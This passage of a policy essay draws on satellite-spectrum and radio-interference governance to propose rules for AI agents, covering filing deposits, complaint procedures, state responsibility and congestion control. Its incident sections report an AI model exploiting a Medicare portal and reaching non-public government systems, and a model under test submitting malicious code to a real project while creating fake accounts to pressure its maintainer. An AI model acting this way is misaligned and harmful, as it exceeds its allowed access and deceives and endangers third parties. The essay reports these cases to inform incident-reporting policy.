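An operator that wanted only 10,000 satellites could launch them by 2034 and keep its claim to the other 86,714 until the end of 2037. Over-filing would still let it hold the extra room for three more years after the first nine.

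Falle and colleagues doubt that the milestones deter anyone, because operators filed for over 900,000 satellites after governments adopted them. This is strong evidence about deterrence, but we can learn little from it about whether the milestones will clear away unused claims, since the first milestone is still years away for most of these filings. Much will depend on how the Board treats operators that miss a milestone. According to the ITU, Canada has already asked the Board to further extend the first milestone for a system called MULTUS.

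### Proposals before the 2027 conference

Most of the recent proposals concern fees. Each member state can choose one filing a year to be free. The ITU's *Satellite network filings* (2026) objects that developing countries sometimes share theirs with multinational satellite companies. The secretariat wants to limit the free filing to poorer countries or apply it to each country's cheapest filing. It also wants to recover its full costs starting in 2028.

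Tanzania, Kenya and Nigeria proposed stricter rules in January 2026 (ITU, *Contribution to the Report by the Secretary-General on Satellite Network Filings*, 2026). One commercial system could no longer use free filings from several countries in the same year, and filings would be charged at full cost if the main economic benefit went abroad. Operators would then have less reason to file through countries other than their own. The three countries also noted that developed countries accounted for 82% of free filings in 2023 and 2024, so filings that small states make for foreign operators account for little of the expense. According to the ITU, several members of its governing council supported the three countries. In April, the United States opposed the secretariat's method and asked for more work on it (ITU, *Contribution by the United States*, 2026).

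None of this would do much to reduce over-filing. The ITU puts the full cost of processing satellite filings at about 15.8 million francs. Even if the largest filers paid all of it, the sum would be small for a company or state planning thousands of satellites. Falle and colleagues suggested stronger measures, including limits on constellation size and bonds that operators get back after removing their satellites from orbit. Hill asks whether it is time for fees based on market value.

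### A deposit that speculators expect to lose

A deposit can separate serious filers from speculators better than a fee can. Suppose a claim is worth *V* if the project succeeds, which happens with probability *p*. The filer pays a fee *F*, which it never gets back, and a deposit *D*, which it loses only if the project fails. It is worth filing if

*pV* > *F* + (1 − *p*)*D*

In a hypothetical example, a claim is worth €1,000,000 and the fee is €5,000. A speculator has a 1% chance of success, while a serious filer has a 90% chance.

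| | Speculator | Serious filer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | €10,000 | €900,000 |
| Expected cost with no deposit | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Expected cost with a €20,000 deposit | €24,800 | €7,000 |

The speculator files when no deposit is required. A €20,000 deposit deters it and barely affects the serious filer, though any deposit above about €5,050 would be enough in this case. A fee would have to reach €10,000 to deter the speculator, and the serious filer would also have to pay it in full.

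Lyall describes an early version of this idea, a 1996 proposal from the UK and Luxembourg for a returnable deposit of 2% of the cost of each satellite for every 1,000 MHz of spectrum requested. For a constellation of 96,714 satellites using 1,000 MHz, at an assumed $1 million per satellite, the deposit would be $1.9 billion, which would make almost anyone file for fewer satellites.

A deposit requirement would also shut out countries that cannot raise the money. Even a refundable deposit is expensive for a filer that has to borrow it. Borrowing €20,000 for seven years costs about €19,000 in interest at 10%, compared with about €4,600 at 3%. The British and Luxembourg proposal partly addressed this problem by exempting the first 1,000 MHz for national services or for systems serving less-developed countries.

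The model also assumes that a failed claim is worth nothing. If the speculator can sell its place in the queue for €30,000, or get a concession worth that much, its expected gain rises from €10,000 to €39,700 and the €20,000 deposit no longer deters it. The deposit would have to exceed €35,000 to do so. Tongasat's plan depended on this kind of income.

### Mass registration on the internet

People have also over-claimed names and accounts, which cost far less to register than a satellite costs to plan. Registrants of .com addresses could once cancel within five days for a full refund. In the 2000s speculators used this to register millions of names, fill them with advertising and keep only the ones that earned money. In 2008 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, introduced a 20-cent charge for excess cancellations, and within a year they had fallen by more than 99%. Each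 name was worth so little that speculators needed enormous numbers of them, so a very small fee ruined the business. The ITU also lets governments withdraw a satellite filing free of charge within 15 days, but preparing a filing takes substantial work.

AI has made some names that nobody wanted before worth claiming. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that AI models kept recommending a software package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist under that name in the public index. He registered the name and uploaded an empty package, which was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. An attacker could have uploaded harmful code instead. The name would also have qualified for protection under a register that measured use by counting downloads.

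Agents' identities are just as easy to multiply. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had about 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found roughly 17,000 people behind them, and a simple script could register any number. Most of these accounts blocked nobody because an account gave no priority over others, but they would have blocked others on a register that gave priority.

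### A company with no containers

Reserved capacity is the most valuable thing an agent could over-claim. Suppose the Brazilian terminal has adopted equal shares that firms can trade, and a fourth company with no trucks or containers registers an agent. At the earlier price of €40, it sells its 22.5 requests a second for €900 a day, or €6,300 over the week before the holiday, and the three real firms have to buy back capacity they used to hold. If setting up a company costs a few hundred euros, somebody will set up ten to claim more shares.

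The satellite remedies would probably fare unevenly here, though this is an inference.

Paperwork alone would offer little protection, because a language model can write a convincing business plan in a minute. Resolution 49 calls for facts that an independent manufacturer and launch company can confirm. The terminal would need similar evidence, such as a customs record or a haulage contract with a firm it already knows.

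A fee deters empty claims if it rises with the capacity claimed. A flat fee per notice would repeat the ITU's mistake with constellations, and a few cents would not deter someone who expects to earn €6,300. Short validity periods remove forgotten claims, but an agent can effortlessly renew a notice every night, so each renewal would need a fee too.

Requiring firms to use their capacity or lose it could worsen congestion at the terminal, because a firm's agent can send pointless requests to keep capacity the firm would otherwise leave unused. Airlines have flown nearly empty planes to keep their airport slots at a cost of thousands per flight, and a pointless request costs almost nothing. Milestones of 10%, 50% and 100% would have the same weakness, because an agent could raise its traffic on schedule.

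Faked use also undermines the deposit. Suppose that in the earlier example the speculator can pass the test for €100. It then gets its €20,000 back, and its expected cost falls from €24,800 to about €5,100, so it files again. However large the deposit, a speculator will fake use if that costs less than losing the deposit. The test should therefore measure something expensive to fake. At the port, that could be trucks arriving to collect a container, since the empty company has no trucks or containers. Such a test would be much harder to find for an online service without a physical result, such as a code repository.

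Checking who owns each company would help with the ten empty ones, if governments did it properly. A state that sold agent registrations without checks could do for AI agents what Tonga did for orbital slots. The African proposal suggests responding by counting together everything that serves one commercial system, whichever countries the notices come from. That requires states to tell each other who is behind each notice.

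The terminal could also reduce the reward for registering. If firms could not sell their shares, the empty company would gain nothing, but a small firm like the Kenyan one could no longer earn money from capacity it does not need. As a compromise, the terminal could let firms sell only as much capacity as their completed truck visits over the past three months justify. New firms could still use a small share from the first day, but they would have to move some containers before selling any of it.

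## Complaints, disputes and enforcement between states

Suppose the Brazilian terminal limits each firm to 30 requests a second, and the Singaporean firm gets around this by opening ten accounts. The terminal wants the business, so it does nothing. The Kenyan firm can then turn only to its own government, which has no authority over a company in Singapore. Governments with complaints about radio interference from another country also lack authority over its source. Article 15 of the Radio Regulations sets out whom they should contact and what the other government must do next.

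### How a radio complaint proceeds

Jakhu reprints the article, and its main steps are as follows.

1. The victim's side fills in a standard form with details such as the time, duration and type of the interfering signal.
2. If both administrations agree, the operators or monitoring stations deal with the problem directly.
3. Otherwise, the complaint goes from government to government. If a transmitter in a third country drowns out a British broadcast for listeners in Kenya, Kenya tells the UK, which contacts the third country. If the victim is a safety service or a satellite ground station, its administration can contact the third country itself.
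4. The administration that receives the complaint must acknowledge it as soon as possible. This does not mean that it accepts responsibility. If the interference affects a safety service, the administration must also investigate promptly and take any action needed.
5. If the interference continues, the complaining administration can send a formal report of an infringement. The other administration must then establish the facts, determine who is responsible and act.
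6. The complaining administration can also send the Bureau the full file, including the correspondence, and ask for help.

The article suggests mostly cheap remedies, such as changing frequency, adjusting an antenna or taking turns. It sets no deadline in days for any step.

Few complaints seem to reach the Board. According to the ITU, the Bureau received 460 communications about interference and other infringements in the period before the Board's March 2026 meeting, but the Board discussed only a handful of disputes there. Ordinary contact had failed in most of those cases, so they make the procedure look worse than it is.

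### Locating the source

A monitoring station can find the direction a signal comes from, and lines drawn in those directions from several stations cross at the transmitter. This works best when all the stations listen at the same time.

The UK complained that interference from China was affecting BBC shortwave broadcasts. China monitored three frequencies and found only the BBC's own signals, which it traced to transmitters in Madagascar and Oman. But the two countries had listened at different times, and interference can come and go. The UK saw no basis for more talks until China acknowledged the interference, and wanted an independent monitoring campaign. According to the ITU minutes, this requires at least three stations to listen simultaneously for three weeks. A campaign in 2021 had a success rate of about 70%. The ITU's Board did not order a new one. According to the ITU, the UK then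 checked the disputed frequency every day from 26 March and detected no interference, and in July the Board thanked both governments for cooperating. The Board had not established the source of the interference.

An AI agent would often be harder to trace. The terminal's log shows the network address of the computer that sent the agent's requests, which may be a rented server in a third country. The data centre's operator knows who rented the server, but that customer may be a platform that runs agents for thousands of businesses, and only the platform knows which of them gave the instruction. If investigators need records from four companies, and each has an independent 80% chance of still having its records and handing them over, they will reach the deployer only about 41% of the time.

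Signed requests would shorten this process for honest deployers. Deployers with something to hide would not sign, but the terminal could refuse unsigned requests or answer them last. The model's developer can sometimes identify an agent much faster than anyone else because it may have a record of everything the model did.

### Arbitration and the missing sanctions

Governments can also settle disputes about the ITU's treaties outside Article 15. Article 56 of the ITU constitution lets them negotiate, use diplomatic channels or agree on some other method. If they choose none of these, either side can start arbitration. Each side appoints an arbitrator within three months, and the two arbitrators choose a third. Their decision is final and binding.

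A government could stall by not appointing an arbitrator. Under an optional protocol, the ITU's Secretary-General then makes the appointment if both states have joined. Jakhu reported in 2010 that 64 states had joined but that nobody had ever used the protocol or the ordinary arbitration procedure. Italy was a party, as were Malta, Slovenia and Switzerland, which have all complained about Italian radio stations and could in principle have forced Italy into arbitration. Russia, China, the United States, Norway and Iran had not joined.

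Even a binding decision would carry no penalty, because the ITU cannot impose sanctions. The Board can have an entry removed from the Master Register when a satellite network is no longer in use, which ends the government's rights to the frequency. The ITU recorded that the Board did this to China's BLMIT-1 in July 2026, after China ignored a request for evidence and two reminders. But the Board has no general power to remove an entry because its holder causes interference, so a government can keep its rights while disrupting a neighbour's services.

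### Italian radio stations

Italy's neighbours have complained about its FM stations for about 20 years. Croatia has sent around 11,700 interference reports. Many of the stations are not in the frequency plan governments agreed in Geneva in 1984, and Italy never coordinated them with its neighbours. In January 2026 the Bureau's director wrote to Italy's foreign minister, and a department of another ministry replied.

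The European Commission had meanwhile opened an infringement procedure, which can end in heavy fines. Italy gave the Commission a detailed action plan and dropped its scheme of paying stations to return their licences voluntarily. According to the ITU minutes, one Board member regretted that the plan had taken so long and had come only after pressure from the Commission. A Bureau official thought the threat of fines also gave the Italian regulator a stronger argument for changing Italian law, because the courts had been an obstacle.

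The situation had still not improved by July. The ITU recorded new cases of interference, and Italy had not given the Board the details of its plan. France reported that Italy had temporarily suspended their talks on FM coordination because of the Commission's procedure. The Board replied that this procedure did not release Italy from its ITU obligations. The prospect of fines led Italy to produce a plan, which years of complaints apparently had not done, but it also interrupted some of the talks meant to solve the problem.

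### Satellite navigation in the Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania report daily jamming, which drowns out satellite-navigation signals, and spoofing, in which false signals make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Both now affect receivers on the ground as well as aircraft, and interference with mobile phone networks is growing. The three governments traced the source to Russia.

Russia did not dispute this when it met Lithuania online on 12 March 2026. According to the ITU minutes, Russia said it was protecting nuclear power stations and other infrastructure from threats that rely on satellite navigation, and did not intend to disrupt its neighbours. It said military transmitters might be responsible, and cited an article of the ITU constitution that gives states freedom over military radio. Lithuania pointed out that the same article requires states to prevent harmful interference.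 Russia said a different authority controlled the signals' power and duration, and that talks between ministries would take three to six months. In July the ITU noted that the interference continued and that Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports.

The Board had already rejected the military argument in 2025. It held that a war between two countries could not justify endangering the infrastructure and lives of others, according to the ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service (RNSS)*.

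That page also describes a case of jamming that ended much better. Jordan and Egypt had complained about interference from Israel, which at first found no matching source on its territory. After the Bureau arranged meetings in July 2025, Israel promised to transmit only in response to an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for at most 15 minutes at a time. By the Board's meeting that November, nobody had reported further interference.

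### Sweden's contact point in Russia

Sweden and Russia set up contact points to deal with interference to the Astra 4A satellite. When the problem continued in February 2026, Sweden contacted Russia's General Radio Frequency Centre and promptly received an acknowledgement. Sweden called the new channel effective for raising the issue, but the interference was continuing on 20 March, according to the ITU minutes.

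The contact point got Sweden a fast reply but had not stopped the interference. Some other countries have achieved less. Luxembourg asked Russia for a contact point of its own, even though the interference it had complained about was over. By the March meeting, Russia had not responded to the Bureau's attempt to arrange a meeting.

### Starlink terminals in Iran

Iran complains that people there use Starlink, a satellite service it never authorised, through unlicensed terminals. The Board has discussed the complaint since March 2023. Under an ITU resolution, the governments that file for a satellite system must cooperate "to the maximum extent possible" when another country cannot stop unauthorised terminals on its own. Iran says the terminals are too small and portable for it to find them all. The Board found that Starlink can locate terminals and switch them off remotely.

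Norway was at first the only government responsible for the filings, but the United States has since joined it. In a submission to the Board's March 2026 meeting, the United States argued that the Board had exceeded its mandate and was reading requirements into texts that governments had deliberately kept narrow. The Board rejected this argument and concluded that Norway was breaking the rules. According to the ITU minutes, Iran wanted the Board to suspend Starlink's frequency assignments, but the Board said it had no authority to do so. The Board publishes its findings on a web page and will report the case to the 2027 conference. The ITU recorded that by July neither Norway nor the United States had answered Iran's latest complaint.

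A serious argument against giving the Board more power is that it might have cut off people in Iran who had no other way to get online. Iran links the terminals to what it calls terrorist operations, while the United States points to protests in Iran and the government's shutdown of the internet. The same problem would arise if foreign AI agents needed a government's consent to operate in its country, because the government could refuse agents that bring its citizens uncensored news.

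### Which complaints succeed

Accidental interference should be easier to resolve because nobody benefits from it, but it can still take a lot of work. Jakhu mentions a European satellite, built for €315 million to measure soil moisture and ocean salinity, that picked up illegal, overly powerful transmissions in a protected band. The European Space Agency had to get them shut down through what it called a tricky and lengthy process, perhaps one country at a time.

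Motive alone doesn't explain which of the Board's cases get resolved, though. Pirates in Iraq deliberately sent their own signals through the French-registered satellite EUTELSAT 70B. France located them and wrote to Iraq, which did not reply but took action, and the interference stopped on 27 February 2026. Italian stations presumably just want to reach Italian listeners, yet that dispute has lasted for decades. The outcome seems to depend more on how much the responsible government would lose by stopping the interference. The middle column below is an inference from the cases.

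| Case | What the responsible government would lose | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pirates in Iraq | Very little | Stopped in February 2026 |
| Israeli jamming | Some protection, though short transmissions remain possible | No further complaints by November 2025 |
| Italian FM stations | A fight with its own broadcasters and perhaps its courts | New cases in July 2026 |
| Russian jamming | Protection from attack during a war | Continuing in July 2026 |
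| Starlink in Iran | A way around Iran's internet shutdown | Continuing in July 2026 |

Most interference between freight agents would probably resemble the Iraqi case. Singapore gains little from one firm's ten accounts, so it might act once it knows about them. It would be much less willing to act against an agent its own security services were using.

### Why governments comply without sanctions

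Countries that share a border can disturb each other's broadcasts, and they will be neighbours for a long time, so game theorists would describe their situation as a repeated game. In each round, a government either restrains its operators or lets them interfere. Suppose restraint is worth 3 to the government and interference is worth 5. If the neighbours trace the interference, which happens with probability *q*, they stop cooperating for good and the government gets only 1 in every later round.

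The discount factor δ measures how much the government values the next round compared with this one. At 0.9, a benefit in the next round is worth 90% of the same benefit now. Restraint is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A government that cheats once gets 5 now and then faces punishment if the neighbours trace it, or a return to normal if they don't. It will therefore cooperate if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[*q* × 1/(1 − δ) + (1 − *q*) × 3/(1 − δ)]

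which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

To stay honest, a government needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 if its neighbours always trace cheating, 0.8 if they trace it a quarter of the time, and 0.91 if they trace it one time in ten. Better tracing can therefore keep less patient governments honest even without an added penalty.

A harsher punishment has a similar effect. If it lowers a caught cheater's later payoff from 1 to −5, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter cheating even when the neighbours trace only a quarter of it. The European Commission's fines may eventually have this effect on Italy.

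The model may also explain why tracing has not stopped the jamming in the Baltic region, where everyone knows the source. Relations there are so bad that Russia may have little cooperation left to lose. If restraint is worth only 1.5 a round to a government instead of 3, the government will hold back only if its discount factor is at least 0.875, even when its neighbours always catch it. If jamming is also worth more than 5 because it protects power stations, the minimum discount factor is higher still.

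Delay also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a round lasts a week and the neighbours always trace cheating, but only after 12 weeks. The cheat collects 5 in each of those weeks, so cooperation requires a weekly discount factor of at least 0.944.

Some countries would find it harder to retaliate over AI agents than over radio interference, where neighbours can usually hurt each other about equally. Kenya, for example, has few agents that American companies would miss, so it could not do much to punish the United States for ignoring a complaint. A group of African states acting together might have more influence, especially if they controlled access to markets that foreign deployers wanted.

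Permanent punishment would also be reckless when tracing is unreliable. In the dispute over the BBC's broadcasts, each side had measurements that seemed to support its position. If one wrong accusation ended all cooperation, both governments would lose. A short penalty that ends when the interference stops is safer, although it deters somewhat less.

### When a state is responsible for a private agent

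General international law does not usually hold a state responsible for the actions of a private company, such as a freight firm in Singapore. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and the army, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

The state may still have a duty of due diligence. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

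For AI agents, this would mean that a government must make a reasonable effort to stop an agent on its territory once it knows the agent is violating another state's rights. A government that didn't know, or could do nothing, would probably not have broken the rule. A formal complaint is therefore a good way to prove that the government knew. However, delay alone at a port may not violate any of Kenya's rights as a state, so the rule might not cover the freight firms.

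States also disagree on whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts included a version of it in 2015, but as a voluntary norm, and the United States and Israel have questioned whether it is a legal obligation there.

The principle also focuses on the territory where an activity takes place, which may not be the deployer's home state. If a Danish shop owner's agent runs in an Irish data centre, Ireland might have to act. The radio treaty avoids some of this uncertainty because each government must make the operators it authorises follow the rules. Governments do not generally license AI agents, so states would need a new agreement to make Denmark the sponsoring state. Private law separately determines whether the victim can sue the shop owner.

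### The agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that it got into parts of a Medicare statistics service that the government says were not public. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and the service lets anyone download health statistics without logging in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through this public interface, and that it reached four government systems in all.

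OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what the model did next. OpenAI says it accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that it accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the model had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Novaknown notes that both sides say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

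Bot Mutiny gives this timeline, based largely on reporting by the Guardian:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the system | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and tests | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
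| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

Albanese complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It was responsible for only part of the delay after the discovery, as emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also revealed delays in Canberra. Roughly 58 of the 96 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, another 26 before it told Australia, and the last 12 before the agency asked for details.

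Article 15 would have been little help at the start, because it relies on the victim to notice the interference. A broadcaster soon hears from its listeners when another station drowns it out, but the Australian government apparently noticed nothing for 84 days. Rules for AI agents would therefore need a duty that Article 15 lacks, requiring deployers and developers to report their own agents' serious breaches to the victim.

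The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity offers a possible timetable. Companies it covers must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. If OpenAI had followed this timetable from mid-August, Australia would have learned of the breach after about 59 days instead of 84. Shortening the 58 days before the timetable began would require OpenAI to monitor its models while they run.

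OpenAI should have sent the warning to Services Australia and the Signals Directorate at the same time, with a copy to the American government. OpenAI was an American company with full records of the model's activity, so the United States would be the natural sponsoring state. The American government could then have checked whether the same model had entered systems elsewhere. As in radio, a first notice should not count as an admission of responsibility. Otherwise companies would have a reason to delay notice while they consult lawyers, and a company that expects punishment for reporting may decide not to investigate thoroughly.

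The notice also needs to reach someone who will read it. Services Australia checked its public inbox once a day. At the ITU, from October 2025, a spam filter diverted Armenia's objections to other countries' broadcasting plans into a folder that deleted messages after seven days. Armenia first asked in February why the Bureau had stopped acknowledging its emails. The Board accepted the objections as if they had arrived on time, according to the ITU minutes. Each government would need a staffed contact point for AI incidents that confirms every notice. A sender that receives no confirmation within a few hours should try another route.

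OpenAI was best placed to stop the model because it had developed the model and was running it. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline only if it had known about the breach. The run was presumably over by mid-August, so an early warning would mainly have helped Australia close the security hole and check its other systems.

The breach may not count as harmful interference under the working definition, because nobody has reported that the portal stopped working for other users. It fits better under infringements of the rules, which Article 15 also covers. Governments would need a procedure that covers both, or the most serious incidents could fall outside it.

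### The British test that reached a real project

In July 2026, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) notes that the model had internet access and that its cybersecurity safeguards were off.

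State responsibility is simpler here than in the Medicare case. The institute is part of the British government, so its conduct is the UK's conduct. If the agent had damaged a government system abroad, the UK could not have argued that a private company was to blame. Even so, the UK may not have breached international law, because rogue code in a volunteer's project may not violate any state's rights.

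The institute should have told the maintainer first, as soon as it noticed, because the maintainer could reject the code and warn users. The service that hosts the project also needed to know so it could remove the fake accounts. Anthropic needed the records to look for the same behaviour elsewhere. If the maintainer or many of the users were abroad, the UK should have informed their governments, especially if anyone had already installed the code. The institute could stop the agent by ending the test.

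Under Article 15, an administration must require all possible precautions before it authorises a test, and it must eliminate any resulting interference as quickly as possible (text in Jakhu). The treaty also generally forbids false or misleading signals and transmissions without identification. A comparable rule for agents would require testers to keep dangerous agents off the live internet, or at least to label their traffic in a way that a maintainer can check. A label alone would not have been reliable here, since this model was creating fake identities, so the testers' network would have to add it to every message.

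The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, although the model's answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. Warning an agent therefore cannot replace having someone who can cut its connection.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. These could help the two countries handle incidents involving agents, because their companies develop most of the leading models. If copies of a Chinese model began overloading American systems, officials could quickly ask whether the cause was an attack or a fault.

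Sweden's experience with Russia suggests that a contact point can produce a prompt reply, but that the reply may not fix anything. A prompt reply is still valuable when either side might mistake an accident for an attack. Sometimes the other state doesn't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

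Regular meetings can make such a channel more useful. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules and signals to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, and their navies met every year to review incidents. Such meetings let officials discuss small cases before a crisis and learn which of their counterparts can get something done. For AI agents, the two governments would need to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, how fast to reply and which records to preserve.

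A channel between two countries would not have helped Australia with the Medicare breach and would not help Kenya. Most governments would need a shared network of contact points or an organisation like the Bureau.

### Kenya's complaint, hour by hour

With such a network, Kenya's complaint about the ten accounts might proceed as follows. The suggested times assume that the Kenyan firm is losing slots every hour because of delays at the terminal.

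| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | The Kenyan firm sends its records to the terminal and to the Singaporean agent's contact desk, if the terminal can forward the message |
| 1 hour | The terminal temporarily holds the ten accounts to one shared limit |
| 4 hours | Kenya's contact point sends the case to Singapore's, which acknowledges it without accepting blame |
| 24 hours | Singapore checks whether one firm controls all ten accounts, and orders the firm to preserve its records |
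| 7 days | Singapore reports what it found and did |
| 30 days | If the two governments still disagree, an independent panel publishes a finding |

The terminal has to act before the governments do, because the holiday rush may be over within a week. A temporary limit also does little damage if the accusation is false. If ten genuine firms own the accounts, the terminal can restore their separate limits, though the firms will have lost some slots.

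If the terminal refuses to act, Singapore has to order the firm to close the extra accounts. If Singapore refuses too, a panel with no more power than the Board could only publish its finding. But other host systems, such as ports and marketplaces, can refuse an agent's requests, whereas a radio receiver cannot keep an interfering signal out of the air. Hosts could agree to give a lower limit to agents whose sponsoring state ignores findings against it. Singapore's other firms would then have a reason to press their government to answer Kenya.

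## Automatic sharing rules for devices that adapt

On the timetable suggested for Kenya's complaint, Singapore could take a day to find out who controls the ten accounts, but agents can overload a terminal in seconds. Radios and computers change their behaviour just as quickly, yet they mostly share frequencies and cables without any government stepping in, because engineers have built sharing rules into the equipment.

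### Listening before transmitting

Neighbours' Wi-Fi devices use the same frequencies, and none of them has a right to a particular channel. A Wi-Fi device listens before it transmits. If the channel is busy, the device waits for it to clear, then waits a random number of short time slots, typically from 0 to 15, before sending. The random wait keeps the waiting devices from all starting at the same instant. Two devices still pick the same number one time in sixteen, and their signals collide. Each then chooses from twice as many numbers, which halves the chance of another collision.

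A device detects only the signals that reach its own antenna, but interference happens at the receiver. Two laptops at opposite ends of a building may each detect no signal on the channel and start transmitting, and their transmissions then collide at the router between them. Engineers call this the hidden-node problem.

The agents at the Brazilian terminal are hidden from one another. The German firm's agent can detect only that the terminal has slowed, not that the Singaporean agent is sending requests. The terminal would have to publish its current load for agents to "listen" before sending requests.

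### How internet senders slow down

Computers on the internet cannot detect each other's traffic either. In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced such collapses largely to how computers retransmitted data. On a busy network, packets wait in queues, so acknowledgements come back late. A sender whose timer is too short treats the packet as lost and sends it again, which makes the queue longer. On one connection that Jacobson recorded, only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data, and the sender transmitted some of the data five times. Repeated requests lengthen the queue at the port in the same way.

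Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed the senders' software. In simplified form, it now worked like this:

1. A sender starts with one packet in transit and adds another for each acknowledgement, so the number doubles with every round trip.
2. If an acknowledgement does not arrive in time, the sender takes this as a sign of congestion and halves the amount of data in transit.
3. While acknowledgements keep arriving, it adds about one packet per round trip.
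4. If it has to resend the same packet repeatedly, it waits exponentially longer each time. This is called exponential back-off.

Halving the sending rate after a loss and then raising it slowly also evens out the shares. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip, and one sender uses 80 and another 20. After a loss, they drop to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet per round trip, and after 25 round trips they fill the link again with 65 and 35. After the next loss and recovery, they have 57.5 and 42.5. The gap has shrunk from 60 to 15, although neither sender detects the other.

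This depends on both senders slowing down. If the larger sender ignores its losses and stays at 80, the other moves back and forth between 10 and 20. Jacobson's method probably spread so well because it came with Berkeley UNIX, a widely used operating system, and few people would rewrite their operating system to gain some speed. The few companies that supply most agent software could include back-off by default. But a deployer could undo it much more easily, perhaps just by telling the agent to keep trying.

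Packet loss is a late sign of congestion because the queue is already full when it happens. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes how, in 1994, Brakmo and Peterson used rising delay as an earlier signal. The same approach could work at the terminal, since agents can measure how long it takes to answer.

### Permission that a database can withdraw

Some users cannot tolerate even a short period of trial and error. A naval radar needs its frequency immediately, but it may be near any given harbour for only a few days a year, so reserving the frequency permanently would be wasteful. *Embodied Intelligent Spectrum Management* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that several licensed bands are used for less than 15% of the available time or at less than 15% of capacity.

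The United States handles this with a database in the band from 3,550 to 3,700 MHz. Federal users such as the navy come first, companies with priority licences second, and everyone else third. The third group may use whatever the licence holders leave idle, under rules that the FCC (2016) adopted to make fuller use of the band. Access works as follows:

1. A device such as a small base station registers its location and technical details with an approved database and asks for permission to transmit.
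2. The database works out which users the device could disturb, and grants it a frequency and a maximum power.
3. The device keeps checking in. If it loses contact, its permission lapses.
4. When sensors detect a federal signal, they activate a protection area. The database then tells devices there to stop, change frequency or reduce their power, and they have 60 seconds to comply.

*When Machine Learning Meets Spectrum Sharing Security* (2022) explains that the sensors are necessary because, for security reasons, the database has no access to military users' data. A single sensor is imprecise, and a network of them must exchange a lot of data. If the sensors cannot tell whether a federal user is active, the FCC requires them to activate the protection area anyway. When a fault occurs, the radar therefore stays protected but the lower tiers lose access. This can be a heavy burden, and in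 2026 the company Federated asked for a temporary waiver of its duty to detect federal signals.

The database had issued 1.3 million grants to more than 440,000 devices by 1 May 2026 (Keller and Heckman, 2026). At about that time, the ITU's Bureau was taking 14 months to process a satellite filing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the American database applies rules already settled by one regulator, while many satellite filings still require negotiation between governments. *Keep CBRS Rule Framework Intact, Supporters Tell FCC* (Cole, 2026) reports that the system's supporters say it has run smoothly for a decade and want the FCC to leave it alone. They are hardly neutral, but the system would probably not have grown to this size if it regularly disrupted naval radars.

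In January 2026 the FCC approved a different arrangement for some outdoor devices in the 6 GHz band. According to NAPCO, these devices must avoid certain frequencies inside mapped exclusion zones, which protect existing licensed services.

### When selfish radios share well

Databases and back-off both assume that devices follow the rules. Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, asked what happens when each radio system cares only about its own data rate. They treated interference as extra noise, so a link's rate per hertz of bandwidth is

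log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

Suppose two links each have a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, and each receiver picks up the other link's transmitter as strongly as its own. If both links spread their power over the whole band, each gets log₂(1 + 100/101), or about 0.99 bits a second per hertz. If they split the band, each has half the bandwidth but no interference, and its power is twice as concentrated, so it gets ½ log₂(1 + 200), or about 3.83.

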